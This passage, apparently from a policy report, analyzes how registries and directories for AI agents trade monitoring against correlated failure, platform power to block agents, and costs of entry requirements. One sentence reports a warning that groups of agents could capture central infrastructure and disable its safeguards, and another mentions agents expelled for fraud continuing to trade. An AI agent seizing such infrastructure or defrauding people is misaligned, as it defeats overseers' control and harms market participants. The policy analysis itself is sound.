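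Common standards make agents easier to monitor but can make them fail together. If every agent must consult one directory before each transaction, a fault in the directory stops them all, much as the loss of DynamoDB's addresses disrupted thousands of sites. A directory that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. Ten separate directories with the same reliability would each be down for as long, but a typical fault would stop only a tenth of the agents.

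Agents could also store the directory's answers so that they can keep trading during a fault. But if they store them for a day, an agent the directory has expelled for fraud can keep trading for up to a day. A shorter period limits the fraud but makes the market more dependent on the directory.

Whoever runs a registry can also decide which agents may work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could capture such central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. Platforms already have much of this power to exclude agents. Pattison and colleagues describe how American platforms block agents with technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits, often without telling users. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose agent shops for its users, a preliminary injunction suggested that an agent needs permission from both the user and the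 platform. In March 2026, a court temporarily allowed the agent to continue.

Requiring agents to identify themselves makes them easier to block, which strengthens the platforms unless the requirement comes with limits on blocking. Pattison and colleagues propose that a restriction should address a concrete risk, be the mildest measure that works, and do more good than harm. Some platforms told them that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Under the proposed test, a platform could respond to this traffic with a rate limit or a charge, but could not ban every shopping agent or exclude agents merely to protect its own from competition. Somebody outside the platform would have to apply the test and would need access to the platform's traffic records.

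Entry requirements also favor large companies, which can pay for certification, insurance and a $50,000 bond more easily than small developers can. If only a few companies' agents remain, an overseer has fewer parties to watch, but more users depend on the same models and share their errors. Johnson's simulations showed that whether fewer models also means more overload depends on how scarce the resource is and how the agents choose. A registry could make entry easier by requiring bonds only for tasks that can do serious harm, but it would have to judge the danger of each task in advance, and the bonds would not cover harm that arises only when many agents do the same otherwise harmless task.
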